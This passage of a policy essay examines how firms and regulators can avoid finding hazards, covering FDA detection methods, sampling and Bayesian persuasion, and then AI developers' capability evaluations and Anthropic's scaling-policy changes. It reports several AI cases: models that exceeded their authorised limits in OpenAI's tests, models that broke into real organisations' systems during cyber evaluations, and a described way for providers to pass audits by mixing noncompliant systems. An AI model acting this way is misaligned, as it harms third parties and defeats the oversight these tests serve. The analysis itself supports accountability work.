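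The government did little to make grinders test. In October 2007 it recommended that they run at least a few tests a year to check their suppliers' results, but after the industry resisted, it let the suppliers do the checking themselves. In 2008 it drafted advice that every batch should ideally be tested before it left the supplier and again before grinding. That advice was still a draft when Moss wrote his article, and grinders were still free not to test their ingredients.

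## How can a test be chosen so that it finds nothing?

Beef grinders could skip the *E. coli* test because nobody required it. A firm that has to show a regulator or a customer a result can't skip testing, but it often has some say in which test it runs. The firm therefore partly chooses the sensitivity *s* in the sweetener maker's calculation, and under a ban it does better when *s* is low. The clearest legal example is the American rule on carcinogenic drugs for farm animals. Since 1962, whether farmers may use such a drug has depended on what a laboratory method can detect, and the drug's maker supplies the method.

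### The animal-drug exception

Congress wrote this exception to the Delaney Clause with one drug in mind, diethylstilbestrol (DES), a hormone that causes cancer. DES quickly leaves an animal's body, so Congress saw little point in banning it from feed if none of it reached the consumer. FDA can therefore allow such a drug when chemists using an approved method find "no residue" in the meat, milk or eggs.

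The exception shifted the legal question from whether a drug causes cancer to whether a particular method detects the drug. When Flemming, the health secretary, proposed the wording in 1960, he said industry would have to develop the methods and submit them with its petitions. A company with two methods therefore had a reason to submit the one that detected less.

Some members of Congress saw this weakness. *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), a legal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts the debate. Representative Leonor Sullivan reminded her colleagues of chickens that producers had treated with a hormone the government considered safe. Chemists later found residues in the skin, and taking the birds off the market cost $10 million. New methods too often revealed what earlier tests had missed, she said,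 "but by then the damage is done". She moved to strike the exception and lost on a voice vote. Industry witnesses instead feared that FDA would keep looking for more sensitive methods and use them to cancel old approvals. Flemming assured them that FDA would not change a method until new science clearly showed the need.

Detection methods became much more sensitive. According to a food-industry paper that Merrill cites, tests for DES could detect about 100 parts per billion in 1958 and one part per billion or less by 1979. Meat containing 50 parts per billion would have passed as having "no residue" in 1958, but the 1979 tests would have found an illegal residue.

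### Tying the method to a risk

FDA took from 1973 to 1987 to settle how sensitive a method had to be. It published proposals in 1973, 1977, 1979 and 1985. Cooper, its chief counsel for part of that time, wrote that the data they required seemed "wildly impractical" for most of the drugs concerned. FDA published the final "sensitivity of the method" rules on December 31, 1987. They are still in force, with amendments, and appear in the eCFR's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987).

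Under the rules, FDA derives the required detection limit from a cancer risk. Suppose a pig drug causes tumours in rats. From the rat studies, FDA calculates the concentration in the whole diet that would give the rats a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in a million, and it assumes that this concentration poses no significant risk to people. Say it is 1 part per billion. Pork liver is only part of what people eat, so FDA allows a higher concentration in liver, perhaps 10 parts per billion. The carcinogenic residue may be hard to measure, so FDA picks a compound that is easier to measure, called the marker residue, whose concentration has a known relationship to that of the carcinogenic residue. If there are 30 parts per billion of the marker when the carcinogenic residue has fallen to 10, the company must supply a method that can confirm the marker at 30 parts per billion or lower.

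Several of these steps take choices away from the company. FDA picks the tissue as well as the marker, so a company can't submit measurements from muscle if the residue lasts longer in liver. FDA also decides which of the drug's breakdown products need their own cancer studies. A company might prefer to study few of them, because FDA sets the limit by the most potent carcinogen that the studies reveal. But leaving a breakdown product unidentified doesn't help the company, because FDA treats unidentified residues of a carcinogenic drug as carcinogenic, as it explained in a 2023 order in the Federal Register.

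In its 1995 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel said that FDA may refuse a drug if no available method is sensitive enough, and that FDA doesn't have to adopt a better method when one appears. But it said FDA may not declare "no residue" once the approved method has detected some, however small the risk. FDA had been doing that since 1987, when it decided to disregard any residue below the one-in-a-million level even if chemists could measure it. FDA changed its rules to comply in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002), and since January 2003 the residue has had to be below the detection limit of the approved method.

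This change gave companies a new reason to prefer a less sensitive method. Suppose the marker in the pig's liver falls by half every three days after the last dose, and that one method detects 30 parts per billion while another detects 3. Under the 1987 rules, a farmer could slaughter the pig when the marker fell to 30, whichever method FDA had approved. Under the present rules, the farmer would have to wait about ten days longer with the more sensitive method, which makes the drug less attractive. The company therefore does best with a method that barely meets FDA's requirement. FDA recognised that longer waiting periods might cost companies something, but expected the loss to be very small.

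If FDA's estimate of the risk is right, this does consumers little harm, because a method that barely qualifies misses only residues that FDA considers insignificant. The Office of Legal Counsel similarly observed in a footnote that a method sensitive only down to the no-significant-risk level might have practically the same effect as the definition the Office was rejecting.

### When the method measures the wrong thing

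A test that measures a marker instead of the carcinogen itself can miss the carcinogen if the levels of the two don't fall together. Carbadox, which farmers feed pigs to control dysentery and make them grow faster, causes cancer in laboratory animals. In 1998 FDA approved a method that measured QCA, a breakdown product of carbadox that does not itself cause cancer. Later that year it let farmers slaughter pigs 42 days after the last dose instead of 70, because a study had shown that QCA in the liver fell below 30 parts per billion by day 42.

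FDA later learned that carcinogenic residues of carbadox last longer than it had known. Nobody had established how the amount of QCA relates to the amount of those residues, so a chemist could measure QCA correctly and still not know whether the liver contained a carcinogen. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Carbadox*, FDA first made its concern public in 2016. In November 2023 it revoked the method and proposed to withdraw the drug's approvals, because the drug no longer qualifies for the exception without an approved method. But farmers may use carbadox until FDA completes the withdrawal. Food Safety Magazine (2025) reported that FDA had still not completed it two years later, and that 20 consumer, health and animal-welfare groups were urging it to act.

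FDA says it approved the 1998 method based on the information it had at the time, so FDA and the maker may have made an honest mistake in choosing QCA. The method allowed the maker to sell the drug for 25 years, whether or not it chose QCA in order to find nothing.

### How many animals, and how many packets

A firm can also make a finding less likely by testing fewer animals or packets. If a substance causes tumours in a share *r* of animals and untreated animals get none, the chance of seeing no tumours in *n* animals is (1 − *r*)^*n*. With 50 animals, this chance stays above 5 percent until *r* reaches 5.8 percent, so a company that saw no tumours in 50 rats has ruled out only tumour rates above about 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Statisticians often approximate this limit as 3/*n*, which gives 6 percent here.

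The table adds the earlier case of a factory with one contaminated packet in a hundred, again with a perfect test and independent samples.

| Animals or packets tested | Highest tumour rate compatible with no tumours (95% bound) | Chance of finding contamination in 1% of packets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |

To show directly that a substance gives tumours to no more than one animal in a million, a laboratory would have to test about three million animals and find no tumours. No one can run such a study, so FDA estimates the one-in-a-million dose by extrapolating from much higher doses.

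The animal figures are too optimistic, because untreated rats get tumours too. Suppose 5 of 50 untreated rats develop a tumour, and 10 of 50 rats given the additive do. The additive seems to have doubled the rate, but if it had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 13 percent of the time. Most scientists would not count that as a finding. With 200 rats in each group and the same tumour rates, the probability of such a gap arising by chance would be below half a percent.

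Small samples are likely to find contamination eventually if a factory takes them often. A company that tests five packets from every batch has a 63 percent chance of at least one positive over twenty contaminated batches, but each of those batches has a 95 percent chance of passing. A company might choose a programme like this to show customers that it tests regularly while rarely having to destroy food, or because it has a small budget.

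### A test just good enough to win approval

A firm that needs approval can't choose too weak a test, because it won't persuade the regulator. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed how someone who wants a particular decision should design the evidence for the decision-maker.

Suppose 18 of 90 new products are hazardous, and neither the firms nor the regulator can tell which. The regulator approves a product if, after any testing, the chance that it is hazardous is at most 10 percent. Without a test, that chance is 20 percent for each product, so the regulator approves none. With a perfect test, the regulator would approve the 72 safe products, or 80 percent of the total.

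Now suppose the firms use a test that never flags a safe product but misses 8 of the 18 hazardous ones. It passes 80 products, of which exactly 10 percent are hazardous, so the regulator approves all 80. The test misses 44 percent of the hazardous products, and 89 percent of all products are approved. No other test would get more products approved. If the test missed a ninth hazardous product, more than 10 percent of the passing products would be hazardous, and the regulator would approve none of them.

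The test doesn't help the regulator, even though the firms haven't deceived it and it knows how good the test is and sees every result. By setting its threshold at 10 percent, the regulator in effect treats the harm from one hazardous product as equal to the benefit of nine safe ones. The harm from the 8 hazardous products it approves therefore cancels out the benefit of the 72 safe ones, leaving the regulator no better off than if it had approved nothing.

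If a share *p* of products is hazardous and the regulator accepts a remaining chance of at most *t*, where *t* is smaller than *p*, the test that is best for the firm misses a share (1 − *p*)*t* / [*p*(1 − *t*)] of the hazards. When *p* is 20 percent, lowering *t* from 10 to 5 percent would reduce that share from 44 to 21 percent. If the regulator accepted no remaining chance, the firm would have to use a perfect test. The stricter limit has to be believable, though, because a regulator that thinks 10 percent is acceptable will be tempted to approve a product once a test has brought the chance of a hazard down to 7 percent.

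The regulator could instead refuse to consider any test with a sensitivity below 90 percent, which is close to what FDA does for animal drugs. The firm would still apply, because an 82 percent chance of approval is better than none, and only 2.4 percent of the approved products would be hazardous. A zero-tolerance rule alone doesn't set such a minimum, because it only determines what happens after a positive result. Someone still has to decide how convincing a negative result must be.

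The example assumes that the regulator knows the test's sensitivity. If the regulator thought the test missed 44 percent of hazards when it really missed 80 percent, it would approve 96 percent of the products, and about one in six approved products would be hazardous. A firm that understands its test better than the regulator does can therefore use a much weaker test.

### Other choices in the design of a test

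The choice of species can decide the result. A company that had tested Red No. 3 only in mice, gerbils and dogs would have found nothing. A company can't always predict which species will react, but a small pilot study or published work on a related chemical may give it a good idea.

Dose matters for much the same reason as the number of animals. Suppose that a high dose of an additive causes tumours in 20 percent of rats, a tenth of that dose causes them in 2 percent, and untreated rats get none. A study of 50 rats is almost certain to find a tumour at the high dose, but has a 36 percent chance of finding none at the lower dose. A study can also miss tumours by ending before slow ones appear or by starting too late in the animal's life. If the Canadian saccharin study had begun with adult rats, it would not have tested exposure before birth.

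A factory's corresponding choices are when and where to take samples. Some deli-meat plants cut production on the day of an inspector's visit, and a company can swab drains instead of the slicer. Taking many samples from one place doesn't solve this problem, because bacteria often grow in clumps. Sixty packets from one pallet may reveal little about the next. AI developers can similarly choose how much elicitation to do.

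A firm can also change what the tester is sampling. Singh and colleagues show that an AI provider could pass by switching randomly between two systems that each break a rule. Suppose a rule requires at least 80 percent accuracy for each of two groups of users. One system scores 95 percent for the first group and 70 percent for the second, and the other does the reverse. If the provider sends each request to one of them at random, both groups get 82.5 percent accuracy and the provider passes without improving either system. Singh and colleagues prove that their licensing scheme can sort providers correctly only if no mixture of rule-breaking results counts as compliant. A checklist of separate requirements often fails this condition.

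Finally, a laboratory can do careless work. In 1975 FDA suspended its approval of the sweetener aspartame after an audit raised questions about animal studies by or for the manufacturer. Merrill says other sources pointed to dubious laboratory practices and possible misrepresentation. FDA approved aspartame in 1981 after further review. A regulator may therefore need the laboratory's records as well as the study's design to judge how sensitive a test was.

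### Testing again until the result is negative

A company that gets a positive result can sometimes test again and rely on the new result. If one packet in a hundred in a batch is contaminated, a single round of sixty samples finds nothing 55 percent of the time. If the company may run up to three rounds and release the batch after the first clean one, the batch passes 91 percent of the time. Each round is as sensitive as before, but the company disregards a positive result whenever a later round is clean, so the chance of stopping the batch falls from 45 percent to 9 percent.

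The Peanut Corporation of America did something like this. In 2008 and 2009, *Salmonella* in its peanut products made more than 700 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. FDA inspectors found from the company's records that it had shipped products that had tested positive for *Salmonella*, in some cases after a second test came back negative and in others without waiting for a second result. It had also given customers false certificates about its testing. A federal jury convicted its former president, Stewart Parnell, in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison in 2015.

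The false certificates were plainly concealment. The retests are harder to classify, because a company might honestly believe that the first result was a laboratory error. Suppose that 1 percent of batches are contaminated, and that a test catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of clean batches. A batch that tests positive then has only about a 15 percent chance of being contaminated, so the company has good reason to want a second test. If that test is negative, the chance falls to 1.9 percent. This is still nearly twice what it was before any testing, so the company has no basis for ignoring the first result.

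The 2003 *Listeria* rule for meat avoids this problem, because a negative retest can't clear food that has touched a surface with *L. monocytogenes* on it. However, this means the plant will sometimes have to reprocess or destroy safe food.

### Honest reasons for a weaker test

A firm that uses an insensitive test may have no better one. Merrill quotes a pesticide chemist who said that before 1955 laboratories usually reported residues below 0.05 parts per million as zero "in all good faith". When FDA researchers surveyed food between 1980 and 1982, they found residues of sixty chemicals, thirty-nine of them at levels below that old limit. An older method also missed the carcinogenic impurity in the dye Green No. 6, because its detection limit was about 250 parts per million and perhaps considerably higher. By 1982 chemists with better equipment had measured an average of 393 parts per million.

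Regulators sometimes loosen a test requirement for good scientific reasons. FDA's animal-drug rules once required companies to feed the drug to animals in long-term studies. The trade journalist Laughman reports that FDA dropped this requirement because research had shown that such studies might not be the best way to look for carcinogens. A company that now proposes a different study may be trying to avoid finding tumours or to run a better test, and FDA has to judge from the study's design which it is.

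Cost is the most common honest reason for choosing a weaker test, and it can be checked by comparing the extra cost of a better test with its value to the firm. In the sweetener maker's case, raising the sensitivity from 0.3 to 0.9 was worth $4.8 million to the firm under the graded rule. If the better test cost an extra $6 million, even a firm under that rule would turn it down. If it cost an extra $1 million, a firm would buy it under the graded rule but not under a ban. Refusing a cheap improvement is therefore better evidence of avoidance than refusing an expensive one, although a firm that doesn't care about safety might refuse both.

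A firm's other behaviour can help reveal its motive. A company looks suspicious if it uses a sensitive test for its own screening but a weaker one for the regulator, or if it changes laboratories straight after a positive result. Some deli-meat plants kept a suspect machine idle on inspection day. Saving money can't easily explain this, because the plants were deciding what to sample based on what they expected the inspector to find.

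## Have AI developers felt pressure not to find dangerous capabilities?

People at Anthropic have felt this pressure, according to Holden Karnofsky, who works there. In February 2026 he wrote that he had felt "enormous" pressure to declare that the company's models lacked certain dangerous capabilities. His account is valuable because outsiders usually have to guess at a firm's motives from the tests it chose, but he gave it while defending a change in Anthropic's safety policy. Developers have also announced dangers they had not proved, which seems unlikely behavior for a firm afraid of such findings.

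### How a finding could lead to a pause

Anthropic voluntarily published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains how the policy worked. It listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

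In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed a threshold and the stricter safeguards were in place.

The consequences of a finding therefore depended on whether Anthropic could build the required safeguards. It could build those for the nearest threshold, which was the ability to help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. That threshold required ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material) and better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

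Two further thresholds were much harder to prepare for: CBRN-4, the ability to give substantial help to a state's weapons programme, and AI R&D-5, the ability to speed up AI research dramatically. Anthropic never clearly defined the safeguards these would require, but people took them to include protecting the weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in the time available without pausing, perhaps for years.

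In the sweetener maker's terms, a finding at the ASL-3 threshold meant losing *m*, the price of a fix. No fix existed at the harder thresholds, so a finding there might have meant losing closer to *V*. The written policy was graded, but it came close to zero tolerance for the most serious findings.

Anthropic's policy did have an escape clause. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely to ever pause. If everyone at the company had agreed, finding a dangerous capability would have been much less frightening.

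Some Anthropic employees apparently did believe the commitment to pause was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them. Habryka says some also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. This is one critic's memory of private conversations, but Mowshowitz also quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who had insisted publicly that the conditions for pausing were "very clear".

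### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pushing for changes to its policy the next month, and led the rewrite that the company released on 24 February 2026. He published his account the same day, as his personal view.

Karnofsky says the ASL-3 threshold led to real work. Users can sometimes get around a model's refusals with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks. He believes the policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Having a public goal also helped them get cooperation from busy teams elsewhere in the company, who had to keep the classifiers' running costs low and deal with customers whose harmless requests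 were blocked.

Karnofsky is less sure about the effect on security. The policy led Anthropic to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. He worries that the company neglected duller, more general improvements as a result.

The preparations for ASL-4 went differently, he says, because the goals were so daunting and abstract that the urgency disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots, or they could improve security bit by bit and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Declaring that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he saw little benefit to the public because competitors would have carried on. He felt pressure not to make that declaration, and also to conclude that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think the company actually made unreasonable decisions.

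By his account, the same company, under the same policy, worked hard at the threshold where a finding led to a manageable fix, but felt pressure to deny the finding at the threshold where it led to a pause. This roughly fits the sweetener maker's calculation. But ASL-4 was also further off, and people often work less urgently towards a distant goal, whatever the penalty for missing it.

He had a reason to emphasise the pressure, because it was one of his arguments for dropping the pause commitment. But he was also criticising a type of policy he had helped to invent, and telling the public that his employer had made safety judgments under pressure, which are reasons to take his account seriously. Williams and Freund also mention the incentive not to declare thresholds, but they report Anthropic's reasoning and offer no independent evidence for it.

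The pressure Karnofsky describes was about what to declare once the evidence was in. He doesn't say that anyone skipped a test or held back in eliciting a model's capabilities. His account resembles the FDA's long effort to avoid finding that a dye "induced" cancer more than a firm's refusal to run the rat study.

### Signs in Anthropic's own records

Anthropic once used weaker tests than it should have. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic elicitation techniques. Testers hadn't always asked the model to reason step by step or counted the best of several attempts at a task. These techniques take little effort and can make a large difference. For example, a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

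Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, which makes it less likely that it skipped such easy techniques to avoid finding dangerous capabilities. It said it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. It had also finished its latest round of evaluations three days late because staff were improving their elicitation, which they probably would not have done if they hoped to find nothing.

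By early 2026, judgment had become more of a difficulty than testing. Another threshold, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the threshold from its rewritten policy.

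The timing looks bad, although Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for a year. A great deal depended on subjective judgment when one answer was more convenient than the other, but that doesn't show the answer was wrong.

### What replaced the pause commitment

Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic mainly argued that if it stopped while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. The stricter safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. It promised instead a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months.

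Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps this approach. The table compares the main consequences of a finding.

| What Anthropic finds | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A model can help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, or a pause | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 |
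| A model can automate an entry-level researcher's work | A written case that the risks are acceptable | No such threshold |
| AI dramatically speeds up AI research | Much stricter safeguards, or a pause | Security research, closer internal monitoring, and Risk Reports with outside review |

Under version 3.4, Anthropic no longer has to pause to make its models safer, but it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. It must discuss in each Risk Report whether it has crossed a threshold, and it must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest because an unwelcome conclusion no longer has drastic consequences.

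Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly, which they preferred. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they objected that the company would largely be evaluating its own work.

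Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to admit the change than to break the policy quietly. But he says Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that nobody should now treat its statements of intent as commitments. In a second post, he repeats a commenter's argument that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure a capability accurately when a pause depends on the result, its experiment in governing itself isn't working.

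This commenter and Karnofsky address much the same problem. Karnofsky would solve it by making the consequence milder, so that the company has less to lose by being honest. The commenter's argument could instead support having someone other than the company, such as outside evaluators, do the measuring.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic still looks for problems without the threat of a pause. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic says it built an automated system and met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. It also has little reason to avoid finding jailbreaks, since it can usually respond by improving its classifiers.

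### The threshold that Anthropic declared in November

If the prospect of a pause had been discouraging unwelcome conclusions, Anthropic should have become more willing to declare a threshold met once that prospect was gone. It declared one met in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 10 November 2026 and quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In an earlier version, Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. In the amendment, it said it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

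This threshold descends from AI R&D-5, one of the two that Karnofsky had thought would be very damaging to declare. Nine months after the policy changed, Anthropic made a declaration that might have obliged it to pause under the old policy, which fits his account well.

Other explanations are possible. The capabilities had grown, and Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to METR findings reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic also had a legal reason to be frank, since a company selling shares can be sued if it misleads investors.

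Investors might even have welcomed the news. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish news item, reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of telling potential investors that AI capable of improving itself is its competitive advantage. Tegmark is a strong critic and this is only his claim, but it points to a difference from food. No sweetener maker would advertise that its product causes tumours, whereas a dangerous capability in an AI model is often closely related to something customers want.

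Even after Anthropic removed the pause, it wasn't the first to see a problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the amendment, examined the company's assessment of its July models. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic may have been slow to reach an unwelcome conclusion even under the milder policy, or the two organizations may have disagreed about an uncertain measurement.

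On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to strengthen security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In both accounts, Anthropic accepted a delay that its policy no longer required. But if staff come to expect a delay after each serious finding, some of the old pressure not to find dangerous capabilities could return.

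### When not knowing is what triggers the rule

The strongest evidence that AI developers don't generally fear finding dangerous capabilities comes from cases where a developer acted on a danger it hadn't confirmed. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping people build weapons was low. According to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial.

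OpenAI has done something similar with its own scale, on which "High" and "Critical" models need increasingly strict controls. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In August, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks.

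Under a rule like this, ignorance costs a firm money instead of saving it. Suppose the sweetener maker must pay for the $20 million fix unless it can show that the chance of a hazard is below 5 percent. The chance starts at 20 percent, so without a test the firm pays for the fix and is left with $80 million. The sensitive test comes back clean 82 percent of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance of a hazard to 2.4 percent, which lets the firm skip the fix. Testing raises the firm's expected payoff by $13.2 million, to $93.2 million. Under the ordinary graded rule, the same test gained it only $5.2 million, because the firm could sell an untested product without the fix.

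The firm also has a reason to choose a good test. With a sensitivity of 30 percent, a clean result would still leave a 15 percent chance of a hazard, so the firm would have to pay for the fix anyway and would have wasted the price of the test. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the test needs a sensitivity of at least about 79 percent.

Even this rule stops encouraging tests if no available test is good enough to clear the product. That could easily happen with AI models, since better elicitation might always change the result. A developer might then accept the safeguards and skip testing. Anthropic's randomised trial suggests that it didn't skip testing, at least for biological weapons.

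Under the rule, someone must also decide whether a danger remains possible. Anthropic and OpenAI made that decision about their own models. A company under pressure could announce that it has ruled the danger out, and outsiders would be unable to tell whether it had judged soundly or chosen the convenient answer.

Both companies also made their precautionary announcements when they could handle the consequences. Anthropic had been preparing its ASL-3 safeguards since at least 2024. In the same month that it activated them, it changed a footnote so that the security measures no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks stopping such insiders was an unrealistic goal in the time available, and he may be right. But Anthropic still made the required response somewhat easier before it acknowledged a possible danger.

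OpenAI, similarly, could sell a Critical model with restrictions. It also claimed that Astra led the field in cybersecurity, so the classification may have helped advertise the model's strength. These cases show that developers will announce a possible danger when they can still sell the product, but not what they would do if the announcement meant withdrawing it, which is the situation in which Karnofsky felt pressure.

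OpenAI's next model is evidence against the view that developers avoid bad results, because the company ran a test that could hurt its business and acted on the result. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in the company's own tests.

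The tests in this case concerned the model's behaviour, which a developer has commercial reasons to study. Customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions, and a developer that releases such a model may have to pay for the damage. In the sweetener maker's terms, *L* was probably high. The loss from acting on the result may also have been limited, since Techkoll lists the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If that was in effect a repaired version, OpenAI lost some weeks of sales but kept the product. Nobody outside the company can know how many tests it decided not to run.

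### When the test itself does harm

A developer can also have a good reason to stop testing. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during badly configured cyber evaluations, the Anadolu Agency reported. The incidents dated back to April. One model, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, as it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and resumed them later in the summer.

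When a developer tests whether a model can attack networks, the model may attack a real one, whereas a rat study of a sweetener can't poison the public. The cost of the test, *c*, then includes possible harm to others, so the developer may be right to wait until it can test safely, even if it badly wants to know the answer. A drop in the number of evaluations is therefore not enough to show strategic ignorance. A company that wanted to avoid findings could also cite safety as a reason to delay testing, but Anthropic disclosed the incidents and resumed testing, which makes strategic ignorance less likely here.

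Anthropic also had a say in how the break-ins were interpreted as evidence about the models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reproduces a list of complaints by a critic, Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that the models had harmful goals. According to Calvin, the company later walked this back. A faulty setup explains how the models reached real networks, but not why they attacked them.

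## What would a zero-tolerance rule do to research on dangerous AI capabilities?

One absolute prohibition already affects AI testing. In Britain it is a crime to create sexual images of children with an AI model, even if the children are fictitious, and in the United States it generally is too. Neither country has had a general exception for safety research, so a developer that tests whether its model can produce such images risks committing the crime.

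### When the test itself is a crime

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, co-wrote a July 2025 report on AI-generated abuse imagery. She believes AI companies may sincerely want to make their models safer but take a legal risk if they test them properly, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). No federal law protects companies or researchers who do this testing. Arkansas and some other states exempt it from their own laws, but those exemptions don't protect anyone from stricter federal laws.

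Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow exemption. The Justice Department could instead promise not to prosecute testers, as it did for good-faith computer security researchers in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one. She would limit the exemption to a company's employees and contractors, so that offenders couldn't pose as testers. She says people in Washington have objected that the idea would only help big technology companies.

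The law has reduced testing by at least one organisation. An engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, told Mithani that Thorn would do more of this work if it could, "but we don't, because there's so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky. Thorn wants the law to be clearer, so it has some reason to stress the problem. But it has no obvious reason to fear a bad result, which makes the law a more convincing explanation than strategic ignorance. Testing hasn't stopped altogether. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts test for this material, though few companies describe such work in public.

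The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, writes in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect testing methods, because UK law bans creating or possessing the material "in all contexts". The Home Office explained in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that, as a result, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked.

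In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to let authorised organisations test models directly. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that under existing law testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images during a test (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The amendment is part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the relevant sections came into force on 29 June 2026.

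Those sections protect no one until a minister uses them to create a defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve, and then authorises particular testers. It is unclear whether the government has made these regulations yet. AISI expects the scheme to cover a small number of developers and charities, and is helping the Home Office design conditions to keep images from leaking and to protect the researchers' wellbeing. The regulations may also make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for an authorised tester to break the conditions.

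The defence will allow testing but not require it. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but argued that developers should have a duty to use the defence, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

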